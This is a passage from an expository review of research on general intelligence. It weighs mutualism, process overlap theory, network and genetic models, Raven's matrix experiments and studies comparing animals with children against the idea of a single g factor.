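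The researchers also simulated a population with no couplings but with capacities that correlated at 0.5, as they would if people had a general ability. The results looked almost the same. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that mutualism with equal couplings and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations.

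### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway's explanation is a more structured version of Thomson's. Every test requires some processes specific to its material, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some *executive processes*, which keep a goal in mind, update information or suppress a misleading response. Scores on tests in different domains correlate because the tests share many executive processes, though few specific ones.

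One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8, with a choice of 9, 12, 14 or 20 for the next number. Most people will think of doubling, but 16 is not on the list. They have to suppress that answer and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Some people who can easily do the arithmetic will fail this seemingly numerical item because they can't set aside the doubling rule.

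In Thomson's model, strength in one bond makes up for weakness in another. Process overlap theory allows this only within a domain. Across domains the chances multiply:

P(correct answer) = P(meeting the executive demands) × P(meeting the verbal demands)

Suppose two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of meeting the verbal demands of an item. If both have a 0.95 chance of meeting its executive demands, they will answer correctly 86 and 57 per cent of the time. If both have only a 0.3 chance, the figures are 27 and 18 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from about 29 percentage points to 9. Executive processes act as a bottleneck, and in a group where they are weak, people fail different tests mostly for the same reason, which makes the correlations between tests higher.

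This would explain why g accounts for more of the variance in groups of lower ability. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* found a related pattern in children from kindergarten onwards. In 26 of 34 estimates across several school subjects and cognitive tasks, g made less difference to performance at higher levels of g, while two estimates showed the reverse. But the effects were mostly small, and Spearman had already proposed a law of diminishing returns for g itself.

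The theory also explains how g can correlate almost perfectly with fluid reasoning without being an ability. Across a broad battery of tests, the effects of specific processes largely cancel out, so g mainly reflects executive processes. Tests of fluid reasoning also depend more on executive processes than on any particular material.

Kovacs and Conway deny that a set of processes needed for nearly every test is a general ability under another name, because the set has several independent members and no single one has to take part in every test. They cite findings that simple laboratory tasks each correlate with IQ at less than 0.30 and do not correlate with one another. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two tasks with loadings of 0.3 on a single g would correlate at only 0.09, which is easy to mistake for no correlation.

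### Changes with age

If abilities start out independent and become correlated because they improve one another, g should get stronger during childhood. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, Gignac (2014) estimated the strength of g at ages from 2.5 to 90 in data from 5,200 people. The strength of g rose slightly up to about age 10, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group had taken. Gignac concluded that the results did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

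The test is less decisive than it looks, because van der Maas and colleagues had reported in 2006 that their simulated population with correlated capacities and no couplings also developed a stronger g as its abilities grew. A flat line therefore counts against both of the populations they simulated. They had also found that couplings of 0.065 instead of 0.05 would make g reach full strength very early, perhaps before the age at which Gignac's data begin, which could explain the flat line. But by their own formula for the end state, 16 abilities with couplings of 0.065 would correlate at about 0.99, far higher than in real test data. At 0.067, the abilities would grow without limit.

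Researchers can test mutualism more directly by following the same children over time to see whether being ahead in one ability leads to faster growth in another. A 2017 study by Rogier Kievit and others found that people with higher vocabulary scores gained more in matrix reasoning, and vice versa. Ren and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026 for associative learning and fluid reasoning in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. A published reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes that conclusion. *Beyond Structure and Change* concludes that g describes the abilities children have reached but does not by itself organise change within a child. It also found that the influence of one process on another varied with age, so a fixed set of couplings would be wrong, and that attention and executive control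 did not drive change at every stage. If these findings hold, both mutualism and process overlap theory would need revising.

An intervention would be better evidence than any of these observations. With couplings of 0.05, the equations imply that if training permanently raised one of the 16 simulated abilities by a standard deviation, each of the others would eventually rise by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The reply to Shalizi cites a 2013 review in which working-memory training produced short-term gains in the practised abilities and none in others. This counts against mutualism but doesn't refute it, because a few weeks of training may be too short for small effects to spread.

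### Networks fitted to test scores

In *Extending psychometric network analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine compared hierarchical g models with network models, which have no unobserved factors. In a network model, a link between two tests is the correlation that remains after controlling for all the other tests. They used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. For 1,800 people who had taken 15 Wechsler subtests, the network scored 610 and the g model 1,177.

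That comparison favours the network, because the researchers chose its links by looking at the same data, and it had 30 more free parameters than the g model. Their simulations suggest that these advantages don't fully explain the network's better score. When they generated data from a g model, the g model scored better on the criterion in almost every run. They also built a network from half of a sample of 301 schoolchildren and tested it on the other half, where it still scored better than the g model, but only by 3,817 to 3,835 (lower is better).

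Kan and colleagues take the results as evidence for mutualism over g, but the results are better evidence that a strict hierarchy leaves out some real detail. A link between two tests may mean that one ability helped the other grow, or that both tests use the same kind of puzzle. Scores from a single occasion can't distinguish these possibilities, and Kan and colleagues don't rule out common influences such as shared genes.

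### Brain damage

Jensen pointed out that brain injuries that impair one ability and spare another are a problem for Thomson's model too. If two highly correlated tests share many of their bonds, an injury that severely impairs performance on one should impair performance on the other.

Process overlap theory fits these cases more easily, because an injury to a specific process should have specific effects, while an injury to executive processes should have broad ones. Damage to the frontal lobes often severely impairs fluid reasoning while leaving crystallised knowledge intact. Kovacs and Conway describe a study by Alexandra Woolgar and others in which damage to certain frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ, while the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain predicted a loss of one point. Damage to each of these regions contributed separately to the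 loss, which suggests several mechanisms rather than one.

Mutualism's prediction about the effect of an injury depends on how long the couplings last. If they lasted for life, an injury that destroyed the first child's reading would also remove its support for arithmetic, and arithmetic would slowly fall from 8.8 to 5. Kovacs and Conway take the theory to mean that abilities interact only during development. In that case, an adult could lose one ability and keep the rest.

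### Shared genes

de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues looked for a general factor in genetic data. They used seven tests from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. For each pair of tests, they estimated a *genetic correlation*, the extent to which the genetic variants that go with better scores on one test also go with better scores on the other. All of these correlations were positive. They averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the test scores themselves.

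A "genetic g" accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance on average. The figure was 95 per cent for one test of executive functioning and 9 per cent for reaction time. The genetic variance was itself small, since the common variants in the analysis explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in test scores.

Positive genetic correlations don't favour g over its rivals. Tests that share bonds will also share the genes that affect those bonds. Under mutualism, a variant that raises a child's capacity for reading will also improve their arithmetic, though if M is 0.3, the effect on arithmetic is only 0.3 times as large. The models differ in the pattern of effects. If capacities are independent, each variant should affect one ability most and the others less, whereas if variants act through a single g, their effects should be proportional to the tests' loadings on g.

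De la Fuente and colleagues tested for the second pattern. They found 30 places in the genome linked to genetic g and 24 where the effects did not follow the loadings, with three in both groups. Some variants therefore seem to have the broad effects that a general factor implies. This is a problem for versions of mutualism in which capacities are wholly independent, although the study could have missed a modest departure from the pattern. Van der Maas and colleagues had already needed to assume weak genetic correlations between capacities to explain why tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. But a variant with broad effects is not evidence of a single ability, because it could affect many separate abilities at once, for example by changing how nerve fibres develop throughout the brain.

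### What defenders of g can absorb

Defenders of g can attribute many of the difficult findings to specific abilities. Women do better on average on most verbal tests and men on three-dimensional spatial ones, and Kovacs and Conway accept that such differences need not involve g. Some defenders also attribute the Flynn effect to specific abilities, though others dispute this. Network models that fit better than a strict hierarchy aren't a serious problem for g either, because a defender can keep g at the top and add links between particular tests, though this makes the model more complex.

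To explain the effects of brain damage, they can appeal to Jensen's view of g as a property of the whole brain. Jensen repeated another person's comparison with two electric motors that run off one battery. Both motors slow as the battery runs down, but breaking one does not affect the other.

If g were one such property, imaging studies should link it to the same brain regions whichever test battery researchers used to measure it. Kovacs and Conway report that these studies link the g factors of broad batteries to different regions, even though the factors are almost identical statistically. Small samples and noisy images may explain some of the inconsistency, but it is hard to reconcile with how closely the factors match.

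Supporters of mutualism have been just as willing to adapt their theory to fit findings. By 2017, van der Maas and colleagues had combined couplings between abilities, overlap between tests and the effects of a person's surroundings in one model. They also made some abilities more central to the network than others. Their main example is working memory, which they note could correlate almost perfectly with g because it has so many strong links. The combined model is more plausible than any of its parts, but it is so flexible that few patterns of test scores could count against it.

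## Experiments on how people solve reasoning tests

Since one ability or many can produce the same correlations between test scores, some psychologists have studied how people arrive at their answers. They record what people look at and say while solving a problem, or they change the problem and see who still finds it hard. Tests of fluid reasoning are a natural starting point because they come closest to measuring g and seem to require manipulating variables. Raymond Cattell defined fluid ability as the ability to "perceive relations between any fundaments, new and old" (quoted in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*). Fundaments are the things a relation connects, and because the definition covers any of them, it is close to a claim about variables.

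### One matrix problem

John Raven, a student of Spearman's, devised the best-known test of this kind. In Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, each problem is a grid of nine cells with the last one empty, and the test-taker picks the missing cell from eight possible answers. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, explain the test with a problem like this one:

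| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Diamond, dark vertical line | Square, striped vertical line | Triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | Square, clear horizontal line | Triangle, dark horizontal line | Diamond, striped horizontal line |
| Row 3 | Triangle, striped slanting line | Diamond, clear slanting line | ? |

Each cell has a shape and a line, and the line has a texture and a direction. Every row contains a diamond, a square and a triangle, so the missing shape is a square. Every row also has one dark, one striped and one clear line, so the missing line is dark. The direction stays the same along a row, so the answer is a square with a dark slanting line. Three of the eight answer choices in the original problem contain a square, so someone who has found only the rule for shapes still has to guess.

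The rule for direction shows most clearly why a solver needs variables. The lines are vertical in the first row but not in the second, so to cover both, the rule has to be that all the lines in a row have the same direction, whatever it is. The solver then has to give "direction" a new value for the third row.

Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule cover almost all the problems:

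| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant in a row | Every line in the row is vertical |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | One square, then two, then three |
| Figure addition or subtraction | The first two figures together make the third |
| Distribution of three values | A diamond, a square and a triangle, in any order |
| Distribution of two values | A vertical line in two of the cells and none in the other |

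### Eye movements and two simulations

Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 university students who talked aloud while they worked on 34 Raven problems. Another 22 students solved 40 problems in silence and explained each answer afterwards. Students in the first group made between 2 and 20 errors, with an average of 10.5.

The students worked in small steps, comparing pairs of neighbouring cells, scanning along the row, and usually stating one rule before finding the next. When a problem had two rules, they stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. When it had three, each rule took about 24 seconds. They scanned a complete row or column about 7 times when there was one rule, 11 times when there were two, and 25 times when there were three. But a single comparison between two cells took about the same number of glances however many rules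 there were.

More rules led to many more mistakes. Students answered about 16 per cent of one-rule problems incorrectly, compared with 59 per cent of those with three or four rules. The number of rules, leaving out constants, accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in error rates between problems.

Before people can apply a rule to a variable, they have to work out which figures are values of that variable, and some problems also make this hard. In one, each row contains rectangles, curves and straight lines, but one pair of rules covers all the horizontal figures and another covers all the vertical ones. Comparing rectangles with rectangles, the obvious first step, therefore doesn't help. On problems with misleading or ambiguous cues, 74 per cent of the errors came with spoken reports showing that the student had matched the wrong figures or could not decide which to match.

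The researchers then wrote two programs to simulate the students. Both start with a written description of each cell, compare cells in pairs, and look for rules from a set the researchers supplied. They restate the rules from the first two rows in terms of variables, then fill in the values from the third row. The simpler program, FAIRAVEN, solved 23 of the 34 problems, as many as the median student, and BETTERAVEN solved 32, as many as the best student.

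BETTERAVEN can recognise more abstract relations than FAIRAVEN. FAIRAVEN has to pair every figure with a figure in the next cell, whereas BETTERAVEN can pair a figure with nothing, as a distribution of two values requires. BETTERAVEN also has instructions for managing goals, which make it look for one rule at a time, record which goals it has met, and go back if it finds that it matched figures incorrectly.

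To see how much each addition mattered, the researchers disabled parts of BETTERAVEN. Without the rule for two values, it failed nine more problems, falling to FAIRAVEN's level. In other versions, rules beyond a certain number pushed goals out of the program's memory. It solved 28 problems with a limit of five rules, 24 with four, and 21 with three.

The programs show that these processes are enough to produce the students' scores, but not that the students used them. The researchers had also designed the programs after studying the same students. A second experiment gave more independent evidence that managing goals matters. The researchers taught 45 students a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player first has to move the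 pile above it, which requires moving the smaller pile above the next disc, and so on. The player therefore applies a single rule repeatedly to different piles and pegs, while remembering which moves are unfinished.

Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's test, even though the students already knew the strategy. Among the 34 students with the higher Raven scores, the correlation was 0.57. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that everyone breaks problems into parts, but people differ in how many goals they can manage and how abstract a relation they can find. If so, a correlation between test scores could reflect these differences but not the shared method.

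### Relating several variables at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measure the difficulty of a mental step by the number of variables a person has to relate at once. Suppose someone chooses a restaurant only by how much money they have. This relates two variables, money and restaurant. If they also spend more on important occasions, but mainly when they have plenty of money, they have to relate three. Hunger could be a fourth, if it makes them extravagant except when they are really poor. These variables interact, so the person can't work out the effect of one without knowing the others.

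This measure fits some of Carpenter and colleagues' results. Two neighbouring cells are enough to suggest a progression, while a distribution of three values is a relation among three cells. On problems with one rule, the first group of students got 6 per cent of the progression problems wrong and 29 per cent of the distribution problems. Students who were stuck often kept looking for a relation between two cells that would explain all three.

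*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions to find the limit. If a fertiliser helps tomatoes more than beans, there is a two-way interaction between fertiliser and crop. If this difference is larger in a greenhouse than outdoors, the interaction is three-way, and if the greenhouse's effect on the difference depends on the season, it is four-way. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). They had to complete descriptions of interactions to match sets of bar graphs.

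Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart". Halford and colleagues concluded that people can relate about four variables at once. The exact number depends partly on whether the outcome counts as a variable. The earlier paper counted it, which would make a four-way interaction a relation between five variables. A sharp drop in one unfamiliar task also doesn't establish a limit for all thought.

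People can still understand things that involve far more variables. One way is *chunking*, or treating several variables as one. An engineer can treat density as a single quantity and relate it to temperature and pressure, instead of thinking about mass and volume separately. But the engineer can't tell from density alone whether a denser sample has more mass or less volume. The other way is *segmentation*, or splitting a task into steps that are each within the limit. Most people add 79 and 86 by adding 9 and 6, keeping the result in mind, and then adding the tens.

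Splitting a task into steps can itself be difficult. Halford and colleagues borrow a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Counting back five days from Friday gives Sunday. If Sunday was the day before yesterday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Every step is easy, but people have to relate several of the days to one another before they can see what the steps are.

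### Following rules and splitting problems

The psychologist John Duncan has argued that fluid reasoning tests mainly measure how well people organise a task into parts. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. The rules specified which keys to press for different displays of animals or shapes. Participants had to explain every rule correctly before they started, but then responded correctly only 56 per cent of the time.

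In 28 per cent of cases, participants got fewer than a quarter of the trials for a rule right. In about two-thirds of these cases, they could still state the rule correctly at the end. Duncan and colleagues call this *goal neglect*. Performance on the rules correlated at 0.57 with scores on the Culture Fair Test, and leaving out the rules that people could not state made no difference. Four memory tests of a more traditional kind correlated with it at only 0.35 to 0.45, although the difference in correlation between the rule tasks and the strongest of these, a test of memory for positions, could have been due to chance.

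Goal neglect depends on how complicated the instructions are as a whole. In earlier experiments that Duncan and colleagues describe, people were more likely to neglect a rule if they had heard more rules in total, even when they knew that the others would not apply. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017), people also applied one rule at a time, but those with lower fluid intelligence still performed worse when the task had more rules.

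In another 2017 study, Duncan and others redesigned matrix problems so that splitting them into parts was almost the only difficulty. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*. Adults saw a grid of four cells containing figures with three features, and drew the missing figure instead of choosing it from a list, so they could work out and draw one feature at a time without remembering the rest of the answer. One version also had no time limit. People with low fluid intelligence still did badly, but most of their errors disappeared when each feature had its own small grid.

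Scores on the modified problems also correlated strongly with the Culture Fair Test, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017). Because the researchers changed the layout themselves, the experiment is better evidence about the cause of the errors than a correlation alone. But separate grids also make it harder to mix up values that belong to different features, so the result may partly reflect binding. People who already did well on the original layout also had less room to improve.

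O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10. The children also did better with separate grids, but those with lower fluid intelligence did not benefit more than the others. So segmentation seems to be one reason these problems are hard for children, but the experiment provides no evidence that it explains why some children reason better than others.

### Binding and working memory

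Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, proposes a more basic limit on how reliably people can maintain bindings, the links between things and their roles in a relation, for as long as they need them. People can lose or swap these links even when they know the relation and everything it connects.

Part of the evidence is a series of experiments that made a reasoning task easier and easier:

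| What people had to do | Correlation with fluid reasoning |
|---|---|
| Work out the order of four symbols from pairs such as A > B, C < B and C > D | 0.55 |
| Recognise a pair written the other way round, such as B < A for A > B | 0.67 |
| Recognise an identical pair, such as A > B | 0.58 |
| Tell apart two strings of symbols that differ only in the direction of a slash | 0.46 |
| Tell AB from BA | None |

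The first task takes several steps of reasoning and the third takes none, but they correlate almost equally with fluid reasoning. Chuderski concludes that people who do well on fluid reasoning tests are better at holding even a single simple binding. The last result is less convincing because, if nearly everyone can tell AB from BA, there is little variation for fluid reasoning to correlate with, whether or not the task involves binding.

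Another study combined several simple tasks, none of which required people to discover a rule. In one, people checked whether three symbols in a row or column were all different. The factor for these tasks shared more than 90 per cent of its variance with a factor for traditional fluid tests, including Raven's.

Discovering rules also seems to matter little for Raven's test. When researchers taught people the rules in advance, the correlation between Raven scores and working memory stayed about the same in one experiment and rose in two others. This weakens the idea that people differ mainly in how well they find abstract relations, but it is compatible with BETTERAVEN, in which goals are important.

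Chuderski cites estimates that working memory capacity shares between half and three-quarters of its variance with intelligence, but warns that these may be too high. In one study, the correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning fell from 0.94 to 0.74 when researchers controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. In another, the shared variance was 100 per cent under a strict time limit but 36 per cent with almost unlimited time. A strict limit may turn a reasoning test into a test of attention and short-term memory, because many people never reach the hardest problems.

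These correlations also can't show that weak binding causes poor reasoning, since both might depend on something else. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) considers executive attention and processing speed as the main alternatives. Chuderski suggests it would be better to test whether practice on very simple relational tasks produces lasting gains in fluid reasoning. A recent synthesis of meta-analyses that Chuderski cites found no such gains from practice on working memory tasks.

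### Rising scores on matrix tests

The Flynn effect challenges all these explanations, because the largest gains have been on abstract tests such as Raven's, which psychologists had thought relatively free of cultural influence. People's basic capacity to manipulate variables is unlikely to have grown so much within a few decades.

Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, argue that people have learned to represent the problems differently. Anyone can match a square with a square. In harder problems, a square may correspond to a triangle because each is the leftmost figure or the only one that changes. A figure has such a role only within the problem, and its appearance doesn't reveal that role. Fox and Mitchum propose that people born more recently are readier to think in terms of such roles.

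The theory predicts both that scores should rise and which problems should have become easier. Fox and Mitchum compared the Raven results of people born around 1940 with those of people born around 1990, and found that the earlier group had particular trouble with problems that required more abstract matching. In *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014), they extended the theory to tests in which people continue a series. If a test measures the same thing in two generations, people of equal ability should be equally likely to solve a given item, whichever generation they belong to. They found that this was not true of series completion, so the same total score can reflect different strengths in people from different generations.

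Variables still matter in this theory, because a role that many different figures can fill is a variable. But the theory suggests that someone may score low because they haven't learned to look for such roles, rather than because they can't manipulate variables.

There are similar differences within a generation. According to Carpenter and colleagues, among 425 US Navy recruits, low scorers' Raven results correlated at only 0.08 with a broad aptitude test. When they took the test as part of a training programme that discouraged guessing and other shortcuts, the correlation rose to 0.43. High scorers' correlations did not change. So before the training, low scores may have reflected how people approached the test more than how well they could reason.

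A high score doesn't prove that the test-taker manipulated variables either. *The minimal computational substrate of fluid intelligence* (Nelson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a neural network trained only to fill in missing parts of pictures of natural scenes achieved human-level scores on a short version of Raven's test. People probably don't solve the harder problems this way, because they can usually state the rules, but we couldn't tell the difference from the scores alone.

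### How much of g this explains

Duncan and colleagues suggest that their account could explain g as well as fluid reasoning. Even repeating a list of digits requires organising several steps, such as listening, remembering, and switching to speech at the right moment. If some people are better at organising any task, they should tend to do better on every test. This explanation resembles process overlap theory, but relies mostly on one function, whereas that theory relies on several executive processes.

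The correlations are too low for this function to explain everything. Rule-following and the Culture Fair Test correlate at 0.57, so they share about a third of their variance, or just under half after correction for measurement error. The function would also have to explain scores on tests of knowledge, perhaps by helping people learn more words. But if better reasoning regularly produced larger vocabularies, the large gains in fluid reasoning should have brought larger gains in vocabulary than they did. This objection is weaker if Fox and Mitchum are right that the reasoning gains came from a more specific skill.

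The evidence best supports the view that manipulating variables is a central part of fluid reasoning and one of several processes behind g. It also suggests that people differ mainly in how much of it they can do at once, since all the students Carpenter and colleagues tested, even the weakest, could find simple rules and apply them to new figures.

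## Comparisons with other animals and with children

Experiments on students can't easily reveal an ability that every student has. Comparing people with other animals or with very young children is more likely to reveal it, because the animals or children may lack it altogether. But adult humans differ from chimpanzees in language, schooling and much else, so it is hard to tell which difference makes human thought so general.

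Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that much of the gap between humans and other animals comes from a single ability, which is that only humans can represent the roles in a relation separately from whatever fills them. They accept that many animals represent relations they can perceive, such as one baboon dominating another, and can combine these representations in new ways. A baboon may recognise a mother and daughter by how they behave towards each other, but on their view it can't grasp that "mother of" resembles "father of", or that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. Penn and colleagues call this the *relational reinterpretation* hypothesis, because humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of such roles.

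Such roles are variables, so the hypothesis in effect applies the variable account of general intelligence to evolution. Penn and colleagues extend it to causes. A falling apple and a sagging shelf look nothing alike, and a person has to notice that something unseen has the same role in each to see that gravity causes both. If Penn and colleagues are right, the same ability supports variable manipulation and the human kind of causal understanding. They consider this ability necessary but not sufficient for language and other human skills, and they assume that it evolved in small steps.

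### Matching pairs by "same" or "different"

The psychologist David Premack devised the standard test of whether an animal can compare relations. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two squares, and chooses between two other pairs, such as two circles or a triangle and a star. The circles are correct, because they are the same as each other, like the squares. If the sample were a square and a cross, the triangle and star would be correct. No shape in the correct pair appears in the sample, so matching individual shapes doesn't help.

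Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more items in each display. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display is and choosing the one that is about as varied as the sample. Researchers measure variety as *entropy*, which is zero when all the items are identical and log₂ n when n items are all different. The entropy of 16 different items is 4, but the entropy of two is only 1, which is harder to tell from zero. An animal that relies on variety should therefore struggle to recognise "different" when there are only two items. In a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons fell to chance on "different" trials when the sample shrank from 16 icons to two, but their performance on "same" trials did not change. The smaller sample hardly affected two humans.

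Other baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge reliably whether two new objects belonged to the same category. This is some of the best evidence for Penn and colleagues' view, since an animal with a general concept of sameness should have learned to apply it to categories much faster.

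*Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015) presents the strongest challenge from birds. Two hooded crows learned to match cards by colour, shape and number, then were given pairs that varied in size, shape or colour. On a quarter of the trials, the crows could match only the relation, and they got mealworms whichever pair they chose, so these trials could not teach them the answer. In the first session with each kind of pair, they chose correctly on 56 of 72 of these trials, or 78 per cent. The other trials rewarded them for matching pairs that shared both a relation and a visible feature, which may have helped.

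The crows could have passed by matching low variety with low and high with high, although their success with only two items is hard to explain if birds can judge variety only in large displays. The test also doesn't require an animal to track which item plays which role. Two circles are the same whichever comes first, whereas swapping Ann and Ben changes who lent the ladder. An animal could therefore pass without the kind of binding that Penn and colleagues consider uniquely human.

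Failing the test, like passing it, is unclear evidence of whether an animal or child has the concepts "same" and "different". *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample* (Kroupin and Carey, 2021) reports that four-year-olds did no better than chance without training. They did better than chance after only eight trials of matching cards by size or number, even though those trials did not involve "same" or "different" pairs. Eight trials of matching identical objects did not help. Kroupin and Carey think that the children already had the concepts but expected shape or colour to matter, and that being corrected weakened this expectation. Animals may fail for the same reason.

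Some four-year-olds don't need even this much help. In *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 110 four-year-olds without training or feedback, and as a group the children succeeded. Those who used words such as "same" and "different" to explain their choices did better, though this doesn't show that knowing the words caused their success.

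### Holes, levers and causes

In the trap-tube test, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube with a hole in the middle. The animal has to push the food away from the hole, because food that reaches it falls into a trap. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli tested four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and after about 90 trials only one had learned to avoid the trap. When they turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and harmless, this monkey kept avoiding it. Three of seven chimpanzees in a later study learned to avoid the trap, but they also kept avoiding the hole when it was harmless. Children as young as three solve the original problem within a few trials.

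Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals had learned a rule about how the tube looks, without understanding why food falls. But turning the tube over is a poor test of this, because the animals lose nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues found that human adults often avoid it too.

Having to use a stick may also have kept chimpanzees from showing what they know. In 2009 Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight chimpanzees a version of the task that they could solve with their fingers, and all eight learned to avoid the trap within 100 trials. One then solved two further problems that shared no visual cues with the original. In another 2009 study, by Alex Taylor and colleagues, three of six New Caledonian crows solved the tube and then a quite different-looking problem, a table with a hole in it. These successes are too few to show that either species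 understands gravity, but they are hard to explain if animals can only learn rules about how things look.

Rats may even distinguish an intervention from an observation. In a 2006 experiment by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues, rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the same light came before food. When they later heard the tone, they looked for food. When they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they looked less often. A rat with a causal model would behave this way, since a rat that causes the tone has no reason to think that the light came on. However, other researchers have suggested that the rats looked less often because they were busy with the lever.

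### Blicket detectors

Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and colleagues developed a similar test for children, using a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. They called these blocks "blickets" and the box a *blicket detector*. In experiments they published in 2001, three- and four-year-olds saw one of these patterns:

| | Block A alone | Block B alone | A and B together |
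|---|---|---|---|
| Only A works | Music | No music | Music both times |
| Both work | Music all three times | Music two times out of three | Not shown |

In both patterns, the box plays on every trial with A and on two of the three trials with B, so a child who only counted how often each block went with music would judge B the same way in both. But children usually called B a blicket only in the second pattern. They had worked out that in the first pattern B made no difference once A was on the box.

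They could also use this knowledge to act. When both blocks were on the box and a researcher asked them to make it stop, they tended to remove only block A if block B had not worked alone, and both blocks if each had worked alone. In a 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz, Gopnik and Clark Glymour, preschoolers saw a toy with two gears that both turned when someone flicked a switch. The children could work out which gear drove the other by seeing what happened when one gear was missing.

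These experiments show that children under five can infer causes from interventions and choose suitable interventions themselves, so they have at least simple causal models. But adults had arranged the evidence so that a few trials would be enough, and the children had only two or three possibilities to consider. Working out which of the many things in a kitchen made someone ill is much harder.

In 2016, Christoph Völter and colleagues adapted the detector for apes, using a machine that gave out food. Like children of two and a half, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans ignored an object that worked only when another was present. Three-year-olds could also revise their opinion of an object after seeing new evidence about a different one. The apes did this only when the evidence came from their own actions, not the experimenter's.

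In a 2014 study by Taylor and colleagues, New Caledonian crows discovered by accident that moving a block released food, but they did not then move it on purpose to get more, whereas two-year-olds in the same situation did. Humans may therefore be unusual more in how readily they turn something they have merely seen happen into a plan than in their ability to learn from interventions.

### Test intelligence and causal explanation

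If nearly all four-year-olds can use a blicket detector, that ability will contribute little to the correlations behind g. Harder causal problems might contribute more, because children differ in how well they solve them. *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning* (Dündar-Coecke, 2022) compared the two in 138 children aged 5 to 11 at two primary schools in Oxford. The children took three intelligence tests, which covered vocabulary, verbal analogies and copying patterns with blocks.

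The children then watched three demonstrations. A stone and a grape sank in water at different speeds, water rose through tissue paper faster than through blotting paper, and table salt dissolved faster than rock salt. For each one, the children predicted what would happen, described what they saw, and explained it. For explanation, a child got one point for saying that the stone was heavy, two for comparing it with the grape, and three for mentioning something like density.

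Scores on the intelligence tests correlated with scores on the causal tasks at 0.29 to 0.47. Older children do better on both, and when Dündar-Coecke controlled for age, the correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.41. Each intelligence test therefore accounted for only 3 to 17 per cent of the variation in each causal task among children of the same age.

Dündar-Coecke also computed one general factor from the intelligence tests and another from the causal tasks, and the link between them was much stronger, at 0.81. By this estimate, g accounts for about 66 per cent of the variation in the causal factor, but more than half of this came from differences in age. The causal factor also represents only what the three tasks have in common, which was not much. With age controlled, the sinking and dissolving tasks correlated at just 0.11. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it attributes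 a further 28 per cent to the block test but elsewhere gives a combined total of 57 per cent.

The study is reasonable evidence that children who do well on intelligence tests tend to give better causal explanations. It can't show whether reasoning ability improves causal understanding, because each child took part only once. Good explanations also depend on vocabulary and on what children have learned about density or salt. And because the study compares children with one another, it can't show whether g and causal understanding depend on the same process within a child.

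### One set of tests for apes and children

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared humans directly with other apes by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

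| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

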